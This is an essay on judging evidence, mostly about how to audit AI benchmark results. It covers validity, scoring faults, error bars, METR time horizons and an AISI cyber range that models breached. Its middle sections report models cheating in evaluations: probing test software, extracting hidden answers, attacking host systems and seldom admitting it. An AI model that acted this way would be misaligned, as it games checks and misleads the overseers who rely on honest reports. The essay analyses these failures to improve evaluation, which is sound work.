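If another team instead builds its own test of the same quality, with its own environment and scoring program, the faults are independent and the two ratios multiply to about 212. The official's probability rises to 98%, compared with 80% after two runs of the original test. This works only if the second team doesn't copy parts that might be wrong, such as the scoring program, because any fault in them would affect both tests.

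Something like this happened to Timothy Durham. A jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted him of rape in 1993, partly because of a DNA match. The laboratory had failed to separate the victim's DNA from the attacker's and had mistaken the mixture for one person's profile. A second analysis of the same mixture could easily have produced the same match. Later tests, which included other parts of the genome, excluded Durham, and he left prison in 1997.

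Philosophers have argued about how general this advantage is. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann modelled a broken instrument as one that gives random answers. Repeating the test then provides evidence about whether the instrument is broken, because a random device is unlikely to keep giving the same answer. They found that a second positive report from the same instrument could be worth more than one from a new instrument. In the notation used here, this happens when $f(1-q)$ is greater than one half. This requires an instrument that is more likely broken than not and that usually gives a negative answer when broken, which few people would rely on.

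Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, thought it strange to assume that a shared fault would push two reports in different directions. They modelled a broken source as having a constant bias, the same assumption used for the figure of 15.6 above. On that assumption, two reports from sources with separate faults always support a claim more than two reports from one source. This seems the better model of a computer program that marks answers wrongly, since the program will make the same mistake every time.

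They did find exceptions for another kind of variety, in which the investigator tests a different consequence of the claim instead of retesting the same one. In one of their examples, a source is 75% likely to be reliable, and each consequence occurs a third of the time if the claim is true and 1% of the time if it is false. A first positive report raises the probability of the claim from 50% to 79%. A positive report from the same source on a different consequence then lowers it to 67%. Two such consequences would seldom both occur even if the claim were true, so a source that always gives positive reports becomes the better explanation.

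*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* uses a more realistic model, in which reliable instruments make random errors and biased ones are not biased every time. There are still exceptions, but in a considerably smaller range of cases. So it is usually sensible to vary the evidence, and more important to vary whatever might be faulty than to vary the questions.

### Sinick's case for many weak arguments

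The same choice comes up in ordinary reasoning, where there may be no data. In 2013 Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training who had worked as a research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for relying on many weak arguments rather than one relatively strong one.

On hard questions, such as whether donors should fund work on the risks of AI, Sinick had previously looked for a single argument that stood up to scrutiny, and found that each new piece of information could overturn the conclusion. Other people seemed to form views that held up better. They offered several independent arguments that Sinick had thought too weak to mention.

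Sinick's main example was the claim that studying a quantitative subject at university raises a person's expected earnings. Sinick listed six arguments for it, including that graduates in these subjects earn more, that many well-paid jobs need the skills, and that employers may take the degree as a sign of intelligence. Each argument had an objection. Perhaps the graduates would have earned more anyway, or perhaps the jobs need only school mathematics. But the objections were mostly unrelated, so all six would have to succeed separately to defeat the case. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of all six succeeding would be about 1.5%. Sinick noted that they were not fully independent and settled on a confidence of about 90%.

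The 1.5% figure is the probability that none of the arguments survives, not the probability that the claim is false, since one surviving weak argument would not prove much. Likelihood ratios are a better way to combine the arguments. Six independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, raise the probability of the claim from 50% to 92%, close to Sinick's figure. If the arguments have a correlation of 0.2, they are worth three independent ones and raise the probability to 77%.

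Sinick also argued that, outside mathematics and the hard sciences, arguments that look strong are often much weaker. As with the broken test, someone who gives an argument a ratio of 90 but ignores the 10% chance that it rests on a mistake will overrate it by a factor of six.

Readers raised several objections. One was that weak arguments are easy to produce, so a person who already favours a conclusion can collect many for it and ignore those against it, whereas it is harder to make a bad argument rigorous. Another was that the weak arguments people hear are a biased selection. Someone whose friends all belong to one political party will hear many small points in that party's favour, and might do better to compare the best argument on each side than to count arguments.

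Selection can make evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose somebody has independently run 20 of the studies that pass 60% of the time if the claim is true and 40% if it is false, and will show the official ten passes if there are at least ten. There would be enough passes 87% of the time if the claim were true and 24% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio of being shown ten passes is therefore about 3.6, but anyone who took the ten studies at face value would calculate 58.

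Sinick accepted that selection and dependence were serious weaknesses, and gave an example of dependence. An investor might like a start-up because its sector is growing, colleagues approve of it and impressive people are joining, but the same bubble could cause all three.

Still, Sinick thought motivated selection was a smaller problem than it looked. The remedy was to list the weak arguments against a position beside those for it and, when the stakes are high, to ask people who hold the opposite view for theirs. A true claim should then have more and better arguments on its side. Sinick also suggested deriving four to eight independent predictions from a claim and then checking them, which makes selection harder because the predictions come before the results. Sinick recommended using many weak arguments and single strong ones together. That seems right to me, although given the size of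 the corrections above, a list of weak arguments deserves as much suspicion as a single strong one.

### Small studies and large trials in medicine

Medicine allows a nearly direct comparison of the two approaches. Often, researchers test a treatment in several small trials, a meta-analysis statistically combines the results into one estimate, and another group later runs a large trial of the same treatment.

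*Discrepancies between Meta-Analyses and Subsequent Large Randomized, Controlled Trials* (LeLorier and colleagues, 1997) compared 12 large trials with 19 earlier meta-analyses of the same treatments in similar patients, across 40 shared outcomes. Each trial had at least 1,000 patients and was published in one of four leading medical journals between 1991 and 1994. The paper called a result positive if it showed a statistically significant benefit and negative otherwise, and treated the large trial's result as correct.

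The researchers concluded that, without the later trials, doctors who followed the meta-analyses would have adopted an ineffective treatment in 32% of the cases where the meta-analysis was positive and rejected a useful one in 33% of the cases where it was negative. Agreement between the meta-analyses and the later trials was only somewhat better than chance, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

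These percentages correspond to 13 disagreements in 40. We can also use them to treat a meta-analysis as a test that predicts the large trial's result. A positive meta-analysis preceded 65% of the positive trial results and 30% of the negative ones, so its likelihood ratio was about 2.2. That is very low for a summary of several randomised trials, and about the same as the combined ratio for the ten studies with a correlation of 0.5.

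In one case, a meta-analysis of 394 patients found that low-dose aspirin prevented poor growth in the womb, and a later trial of 9,364 patients found no such benefit. LeLorier and colleagues thought publication bias might explain such errors, since researchers are more likely to submit positive results and editors are more likely to accept them. But in slightly more than half of the disagreements, the meta-analysis was negative and the later trial was positive. LeLorier and colleagues suggested that these disagreements might come partly from pooling trials whose patients and treatments differed.

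The headline figures probably exaggerate the conflict. Two studies can give similar estimates and still fall on opposite sides of the line for statistical significance, especially if one is smaller. The estimates pointed in the same direction for 32 of the 40 outcomes, and a trial and a meta-analysis never both found significant effects in opposite directions. The difference between the two was significant for only five outcomes, and chance alone would produce about two. LeLorier and colleagues reported all of this themselves, but defended the yes-or-no scoring by arguing that doctors have to decide whether to recommend a treatment.

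*Large trials vs meta-analysis of smaller trials* was more favourable to small studies, finding that their results were usually compatible with those of large ones. Of the 15 disagreements it identified, ten had a plausible explanation: different rates of illness in the untreated groups for five, differences in how researchers had run the studies for four, and publication bias for one.

A more basic criticism is that this approach treats large trials as the correct answer. *Discrepancies among megatrials* (2000) compared trials of more than 1,000 people with each other. Among 289 pairs that studied the same treatment, patients and outcome, 27% gave significantly different results, and the kappa was 0.40. Pairs drawn from the article by LeLorier and colleagues had a kappa of 0.33. Large trials therefore agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with meta-analyses, and some of the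 errors that LeLorier and colleagues attributed to meta-analyses may have been in the trials.

The best recent evidence comes from Kastrati and colleagues, who compared 82 trials, each of more than 10,000 people, with smaller trials of the same treatments. They divided the odds ratio from the large trials by that from the smaller trials, so 1 means perfect agreement. For the main outcomes, the average of this ratio was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.04.

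However, this average included small trials published after the large one, when researchers already knew its result. For small trials published beforehand, the ratio was 1.05, with an interval of 1.01 to 1.10, so the treatments looked somewhat better in these trials than in the large ones. A 5% difference matters because many of these treatments have small effects. If a drug appeared to cut the odds of a heart attack by 10% in the early trials, a correction of this size would leave a cut of 5.5%.

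The second comparison is the relevant one for anyone who has to judge a treatment before the large trial exists, because they have only the early studies. It suggests that those studies share a modest bias but are far more reliable than a coin toss, although a quick reading of LeLorier and colleagues might suggest otherwise. However, the small trials in this comparison were all randomised and not very small, so there is no particular reason to expect a collection of AI benchmarks or surveys to do as well.

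### When a result would change a decision

Suppose the official must now decide whether to require safeguards, and will do so if the risk is above 10%. This threshold would be reasonable if the safeguards work and the harm they prevent is ten times as great as the burden they impose.

A test is useful for this decision only if at least one of its possible results would change it. At 20% the official is already going to require safeguards, so an alarming result, however strong, changes nothing. A reassuring result would have to bring the odds from 1 to 4 down to below 1 to 9. It therefore needs a likelihood ratio below

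$$\frac{1/9}{1/4} = \frac{4}{9} \approx 0.44.$$

The probability of the result if the model is dangerous must be less than 0.44 times its probability if the model is safe.

A weak study that points toward safety, with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1.5, lowers the risk to 14%, and the official would still require safeguards. Two independent studies of this kind lower it to exactly 10%, and a third lowers it to 7%, which is enough to change the decision. But if the studies have a correlation of 0.5, any number of them is worth less than two independent studies, so the risk stays above 10% and the decision never changes.

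The strong test does much better, even with a 10% chance that it is broken. A dangerous model would fail it 14% of the time and a safe one 94% of the time, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of about 0.15 and lowers the probability that the model is dangerous to under 4%.

Suppose the safeguards cost 1 unit and the harm costs 10. Without the test, the official requires safeguards, at a cost of 1. With the test, the official requires them only when the model passes, which happens about 22% of the time, so their average cost falls to about 0.22. Occasionally a dangerous model fails the test and is released without safeguards, which adds an average of 0.28. The total is about 0.5, so the test is worth running if it costs less than half as much as the safeguards.

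An official with a threshold of 50%, by contrast, would start out not requiring safeguards, so reassuring results could not change the decision, and an alarming one would need a ratio above 4 to change it. Four independent weak studies would be enough, and so would one pass on the strong test. A single weak study would have no value on its own to either official.

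## Checks to make before trusting a single test

A 10% chance that the official's strong test was broken reduced its force by five sixths. That 10% was only an assumption. Someone has to check a real test for faults, and audits of AI benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 found so many that 10% often seems too low.

A tester turns a claim into tasks, runs a model on them, scores the output and compares the score with something else. Any of these steps can go wrong, and doing one carefully does not make up for a mistake in another.

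### From the claim to the task

Nobody can observe "reasoning" or "coding ability" directly, so testers choose tasks to represent them, and construct validity depends largely on that choice. Psychologists first faced this problem when testing traits such as personality, and they divided it into narrower questions.

Content validity is the extent to which a test's tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. The Winograd schemas had low content validity because they covered only part of common sense. A test has criterion validity if its scores match an outcome that people already accept as a measure of the ability. For example, a driving test would have it if the people who passed had fewer accidents. A test has convergent validity if its scores rise and fall with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they don't also rise and fall with something irrelevant.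 A benchmark that accepts answers only in a strict format may lack discriminant validity, because it may partly measure how well a model follows formatting rules.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% offered evidence of construct validity. Only 35% compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities, the minimum needed to check convergent validity, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

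These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. A benchmark can also be good even if its designers never published the checks, but readers of a typical score will have to do much of the checking themselves.

A task can easily fail to test the claim it is used to support. In one of the review's examples, some benchmarks reuse questions from the AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score does not predict how well a model will do with larger numbers.

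A check of convergent validity tests whether two measures of the same thing agree. When they disagree, the result can be hard to interpret because either measure could be flawed. METR rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. If time is a good measure of difficulty, models should do worse on freelance jobs that pay more, since pay should roughly follow hours. OpenAI found no such relationship on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, and in January 2026 a researcher at METR wrote that the reason was still unknown.

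### From the task to the score

SWE-Lancer has a serious fault. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent could score 100% on it without completing a single job. An agent is a model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself. Its output may be a changed file or database, which is much harder to mark than a multiple-choice answer.

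Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound agent benchmark. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means the scoring program reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task.

τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates airline customer service, fails the first condition. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent should recognise this and refuse. But an agent that returns nothing also passes these tasks. Zhu and colleagues built one that scored 38%, ahead of an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

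KernelBench fails the second check. In this benchmark, models write small, fast programs for graphics chips, and a scoring program compares each one's output with that of a correct program on random inputs. The inputs varied too little, which inflated the measured rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points. For example, suppose the correct program turns every negative number into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

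Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. A benchmark with such flaws can still be useful. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, errors in matching answers raised scores by only about 5%. The size of the error matters more than whether there is one, and two simple trials give some idea of it. An agent that does nothing should score close to zero, and a set of known correct solutions should score close to 100%.

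Scoring faults can also make models look worse than they are. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of coding tasks in which a model must add a feature to existing software and then pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. Some hidden tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution could fail, while others checked too little to catch unfinished work.

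The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones, even if it got every sound task right. The total score doesn't show whether those passes came from good guesses at unstated requirements or from incomplete work. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, another flawed benchmark, but later withdrew the recommendation.

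SWE-bench Verified also shows what can go wrong when the scoring program works more or less as intended. It has 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects and counts a model's solution as correct if it passes the project's tests. Many people take a score of 60% to mean that a model can solve 60% of such problems. METR (2026) checked this by asking four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change.

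The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had originally accepted, and they approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. On average, the models' acceptance rates with maintainers were 24.2 percentage points lower than their pass rates on the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Some of the rejected changes were only untidy, but some broke other code or did not solve the problem.

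The correction rests on only 47 human changes, and METR's error bars leave out that uncertainty. With 68% observed in 47 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Over that range, METR's figures imply a gap of about 16 to 30 points, so the gap is real, but the standard error understates the uncertainty about its size. The study also found that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, but that result is weak and is not statistically significant among models that were the best of their time.

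METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can revise a change after a review. Clearer instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The benchmark supports the claim that a model can write code that passes the tests, but it has poor criterion validity for the claim that a project would accept the code.

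### What happened during the run

A well-built test can still give a misleading result. The model may have seen the answers in training, failed because it lacked good tools, or behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested.

Testers can check for leaked answers by comparing a model's results on public and private tasks. METR did this in March 2026 for its own set of about 230 software tasks, about 15% of which are public. Most models did about equally well with and without the public tasks. But leaving them out cut METR's estimate of the length of task Claude Opus 4.6 could complete from 12 hours to about 7.

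Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of public tasks about optimising AI research code. Leaked answers could explain this, but METR thought that the scores were probably legitimate and that a few tasks simply had a lot of influence. Opus 4.6 was also good at other tasks of that type, which supports METR's reading. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, but this is not independent evidence.

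Models also cheat during tests. On 21 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task, whether or not the model intends to deceive. The models had to find hidden flags, as in a cyber range. Some searched the internet for solutions, attacked the machine they were running on or probed the testing software for the answer. The Decoder reports that the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

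In one case, AISI made a task impossible by setting it up wrongly. The model tried to get into AISI's own systems by writing code and running it on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. A tester could usefully include an impossible task on purpose, because any pass would reveal either cheating or a fault in the scoring.

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI used another model to search the records of each run, and treats the resulting rates of attempted cheating as minimums. But AISI's staff read the records before publishing a capability result, and as far as they know, no published score came from cheating.

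METR was less successful when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model found ways to reveal hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR was estimating the length of task that the model could complete half the time. Counting the cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the longest tasks then had no data.

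None of the three is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model, while counting every one as a success credits it with work it did not do. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

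### Error bars and fair comparisons

Even if the tasks, scoring and run are all sound, chance still affects the score. A short calculation gives the standard error formula from the discussion of noise.

Give each item a mark of 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it does not. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the average mark is $p$ and the variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

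The variances of independent items add, so the total mark on $n$ items has variance $np(1-p)$. The score is the total divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$ and leaves $p(1-p)/n$. The standard error is the square root of that variance, and about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of $p$.

HumanEval, a well-known programming benchmark, has 164 items. For a model that scores 80% on it, the 95% margin is

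$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{164}} \approx 0.061,$$

or about 6 points either way. The model's success rate on a much larger set of similar items could therefore be anywhere from 74% to 86%.

When a test compares two models, both scores contain noise. Suppose model A gets 141 of 164 items right and model B gets 131, a lead of 6.1 percentage points. If each had taken a different random set of items, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points, so the lead could easily be luck.

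But if both took the same items, the tester can make a paired comparison. Items that both models got right or both got wrong do not help to separate them, and only the others count. If A alone was right on $b$ items and B alone on $c$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With $b = 14$ and $c = 4$, the margin of error shrinks to 5 points, and A's lead is larger than chance would normally produce. With $b = 30$ and $c = 20$, the lead is the same but the margin of error is 8.4 points, so pairing has not reduced it. Pairing usually helps, because models tend to get the same items wrong.

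Nobody can make this comparison from two published totals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should routinely publish the result for every item. It points out that leaked answers and faulty questions are also almost impossible to detect from a total.

Related items make a test look more precise than it is. A model that misreads a passage may get all ten questions about it wrong, so those questions are not ten independent items. METR's 230 or so tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. If the families were equal in size and results within a family had a correlation of 0.5, the tasks would be worth about 119 independent ones, according to the formula for the effective number of studies.

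METR handles this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data. Each sample picks families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within each family and attempts at each task. METR recalculates the result for each of many samples. Repeated attempts at one task add less information than one might expect. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Running those tasks again would have taught METR almost nothing about how the model would do on different tasks.

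In *Position*, Oh (2026) applied three simple checks to pairs of models at the top of ten public leaderboards. The leader's margin in each pair should not be tiny compared with how much it varies from task to task, and the leader should win on more than 60% of the tasks and stay ahead when a fifth of them are removed. In more than half of the pairs, the leader failed at least one check. On MMLU, failures were about as common with 57 subjects as with 7, so adding more tasks of the same kind did not help.

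The third check is harsh because it removes the tasks where the leader has its largest advantage. A model that fails one check may still be the better model. Still, the finding shows that a higher average is often the only evidence for a claim of "state of the art".

An error bar also doesn't account for selective reporting. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good prompts and publishes the best score. If each score varies independently with a standard error of 3.1 points, the best of the ten will on average be 4.8 points too high. The inflation is smaller when every prompt is tested on the same questions, because the scores then have some of their random error in common. Choosing which datasets to report has a similar effect, and Oh cites research in which this choice could make a vast majority of forecasting methods falsely appear to lead.

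To avoid this, testers can choose the set-up using one group of tasks and report the score on another. METR, for example, adjusts its tools on a small set of tasks, then runs the model on a separate, larger set.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR's measure of task length, the time horizon, is a careful piece of work that models have nevertheless outgrown. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people attempt most of the tasks under timed conditions, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

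$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each model. The model should succeed half the time on tasks of length $h$, which is called the 50% time horizon. $\beta$ sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people. The horizon also applies only to tasks like METR's, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen.

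Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |

For the first two models, the top of the interval is about four times the bottom. For Opus 4.6 it is more than eleven times, although the method had not changed. (Lee's figure in April was similar, at 5 to 66 hours.)

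None of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which together with the 12-hour figure implies a very gentle curve. On that curve, the model would still succeed on 37% of 30-hour tasks, so the set has no tasks long enough to show where it would almost always fail. When the bootstrap leaves out several of the few long tasks the model failed, little remains to pull the curve down, and the estimate rises sharply. The bottom of the interval is much steadier because there are plenty of shorter tasks.

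With so few hard tasks, the estimate also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In the March 2026 analysis, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these results were strictly better than the real ones. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve less steep, and without them it could be steeper. Other reasonable curves gave results that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

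The human times are also uncertain. METR thinks 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR estimates its length, and it thinks 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are likely to be overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

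Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the scale of METR's time-horizon chart. An analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on the chart need not be equal gains in ability, which matters to anyone using the time horizon to judge whether progress is speeding up.

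METR acknowledged in January 2026 that relatively few of its tasks were still too hard for the latest models, and in May it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding longer tasks would be expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming METR could find a programmer willing to do it.

On 20 November 2026 METR published its latest assessment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are both growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still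 improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, they graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These additions raise the ceiling, but no program can check whether an evaluation is useful, so METR has to rely on people's opinions. In METR's merge study, maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their projects had previously accepted. Scores based on such judgements need several graders who do not know whose work they are marking, and a measure of how often they agree.

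### A checklist for a new result

1. What exactly is the claim, and could a model do well on these tasks without the ability, or badly with it?
2. What score does an agent that does nothing get, and what score do known correct solutions get?
3. Has anyone compared the automatic scores with the verdicts of people who do this work?
4. Could the model have seen the tasks in training, and does it do as well on private ones?
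5. Did someone read the records of the runs, and how much does the result change if suspected cheating counts as failure, counts as success or is left out?
6. How many separate families of items are there, and how wide is the 95% interval?
7. If the claim is that one model beats another, did both take the same items under the same conditions, and on how many did only one succeed?
8. How many prompts, versions or datasets did the tester try before choosing the ones in the published result?
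9. Does the test still contain enough tasks that the model fails?

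## Why a success proves more than a failure

Even a tester who works through that whole checklist will usually learn more from a success than from a failure. The faults that produce a false success, such as leaked answers, cheating and lax scoring, tend to leave traces that a tester can look for. If none of them occurred, the success shows that the model can do the task. A failure has many more possible causes, from a poor prompt to deliberate underperformance.

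An existence proof is one verified success, which shows that a system can do a thing under the stated conditions. To see why a failure offers nothing as strong, let $p(e)$ be the model's chance of success with set-up $e$, where a set-up is a particular choice of prompt, tools and budget. When the worry is misuse, people usually want to know how well the model would do with the best set-up anyone could give it:

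$$p^* = \max_e p(e).$$

A tester tries one set-up, $e_0$. By definition $p^*$ is at least as large as $p(e_0)$, so evidence that $p(e_0)$ is high is also evidence that $p^*$ is high. But $p(e_0)$ can be close to zero while $p^*$ is close to one. Trying more set-ups helps, although nobody can try them all. (This reasoning applies only to abilities, since one instance of good behaviour doesn't show that a model usually behaves well.)

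### The Zero Energy range

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for the hardest one, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the goal.

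Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated machine for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that monitors each computer for malicious activity. The model received nothing but its objective, which was to gain administrator control of the research section and recover one secret credential as evidence.

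Zero Energy had no planted weakness, so nobody knew in advance whether there was a way in. If every model had failed, the reason might have been that the network was secure. When designers plant a weakness, they know the task is possible, so a failure is some evidence about the model.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour figure in some headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

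Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months on the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Models solved it the first time AISI used it.

### What the result proves

The result proves that both Astra models could find a route no one had planted and take control of the research section without human help, when their safeguards were disabled and nobody was defending the network.

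Few other explanations for the successes are plausible. No model could guess the credential, and because the range was new, its solution could not have leaked into the training data. AISI gave the models no internet access, which prevents some of the cheating it had seen in earlier tests. A shortcut also seems unlikely because AISI describes the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to check them and building their own tools, none of which it had seen on its earlier ranges.

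However, AISI made an error in configuring the range's network. The models should have had to break into the company's outward-facing machines before they could reach anything else. Instead, they could reach protected internal systems from the start, though they had no login credentials. The test therefore provides no evidence that either model can get into such a network from outside, which is a large part of what most people would understand by "breaking into a company". They may well be able to do so. AISI plans to correct the error and test models from both starting positions.

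The mistake narrows the claim, but it doesn't make the successes meaningless, as a fault in the broken-test formula would. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures help to show this, because if the extra access had made the rest of the task trivial, the older model should have succeeded too, assuming it faced the same network. GPT-5.6 Sol is not a weak model. Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that it averaged 94% on separate, smaller exercises in network attack. Astra's successes also make GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy more informative by proving that a route existed.

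No security team was watching, so the runs provide no evidence that a model could avoid detection or act faster than people trying to stop it. This gap may be important because GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's exercises in evading detection and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so the newer model's large advantage on Zero Energy may not extend to this skill. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, or how they would do with their safeguards on.

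The simulated network differed from real ones in ways that could have made the task easier or harder. AISI had to turn off one Windows security feature because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. On the other hand, real companies have employees who make mistakes and old equipment that nobody has replaced, and Zero Energy had neither. Most also rely on cloud services, which the range did not include.

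In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. Both can be true, because the second claim only requires that some networks have weaker protection than Zero Energy.

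AISI says its findings should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*). This is right about the set-up, because better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could only raise the best achievable result. But correcting the starting position or adding the missing defenders would make the task harder, so the findings are not a floor in those respects.

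### What the counts allow

Suppose that each run succeeds independently with probability $p$. The chance that all $n$ runs succeed is $p^n$. To find a lower bound for $p$, we ask how low it could be before an unbroken series of successes became less than 5% likely:

$$p^{12} = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78.$$

The one-sided 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this range is about 78%. The true rate could be lower, but then 12 successes out of 12 would have been rather lucky. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 runs, which gives a bound of about 76%. That count leaves out an interrupted run, which seems fair because the model did not cause the interruption. Counting it as a failure would lower the bound to 66%.

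The same method gives an upper bound after nothing but failures. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

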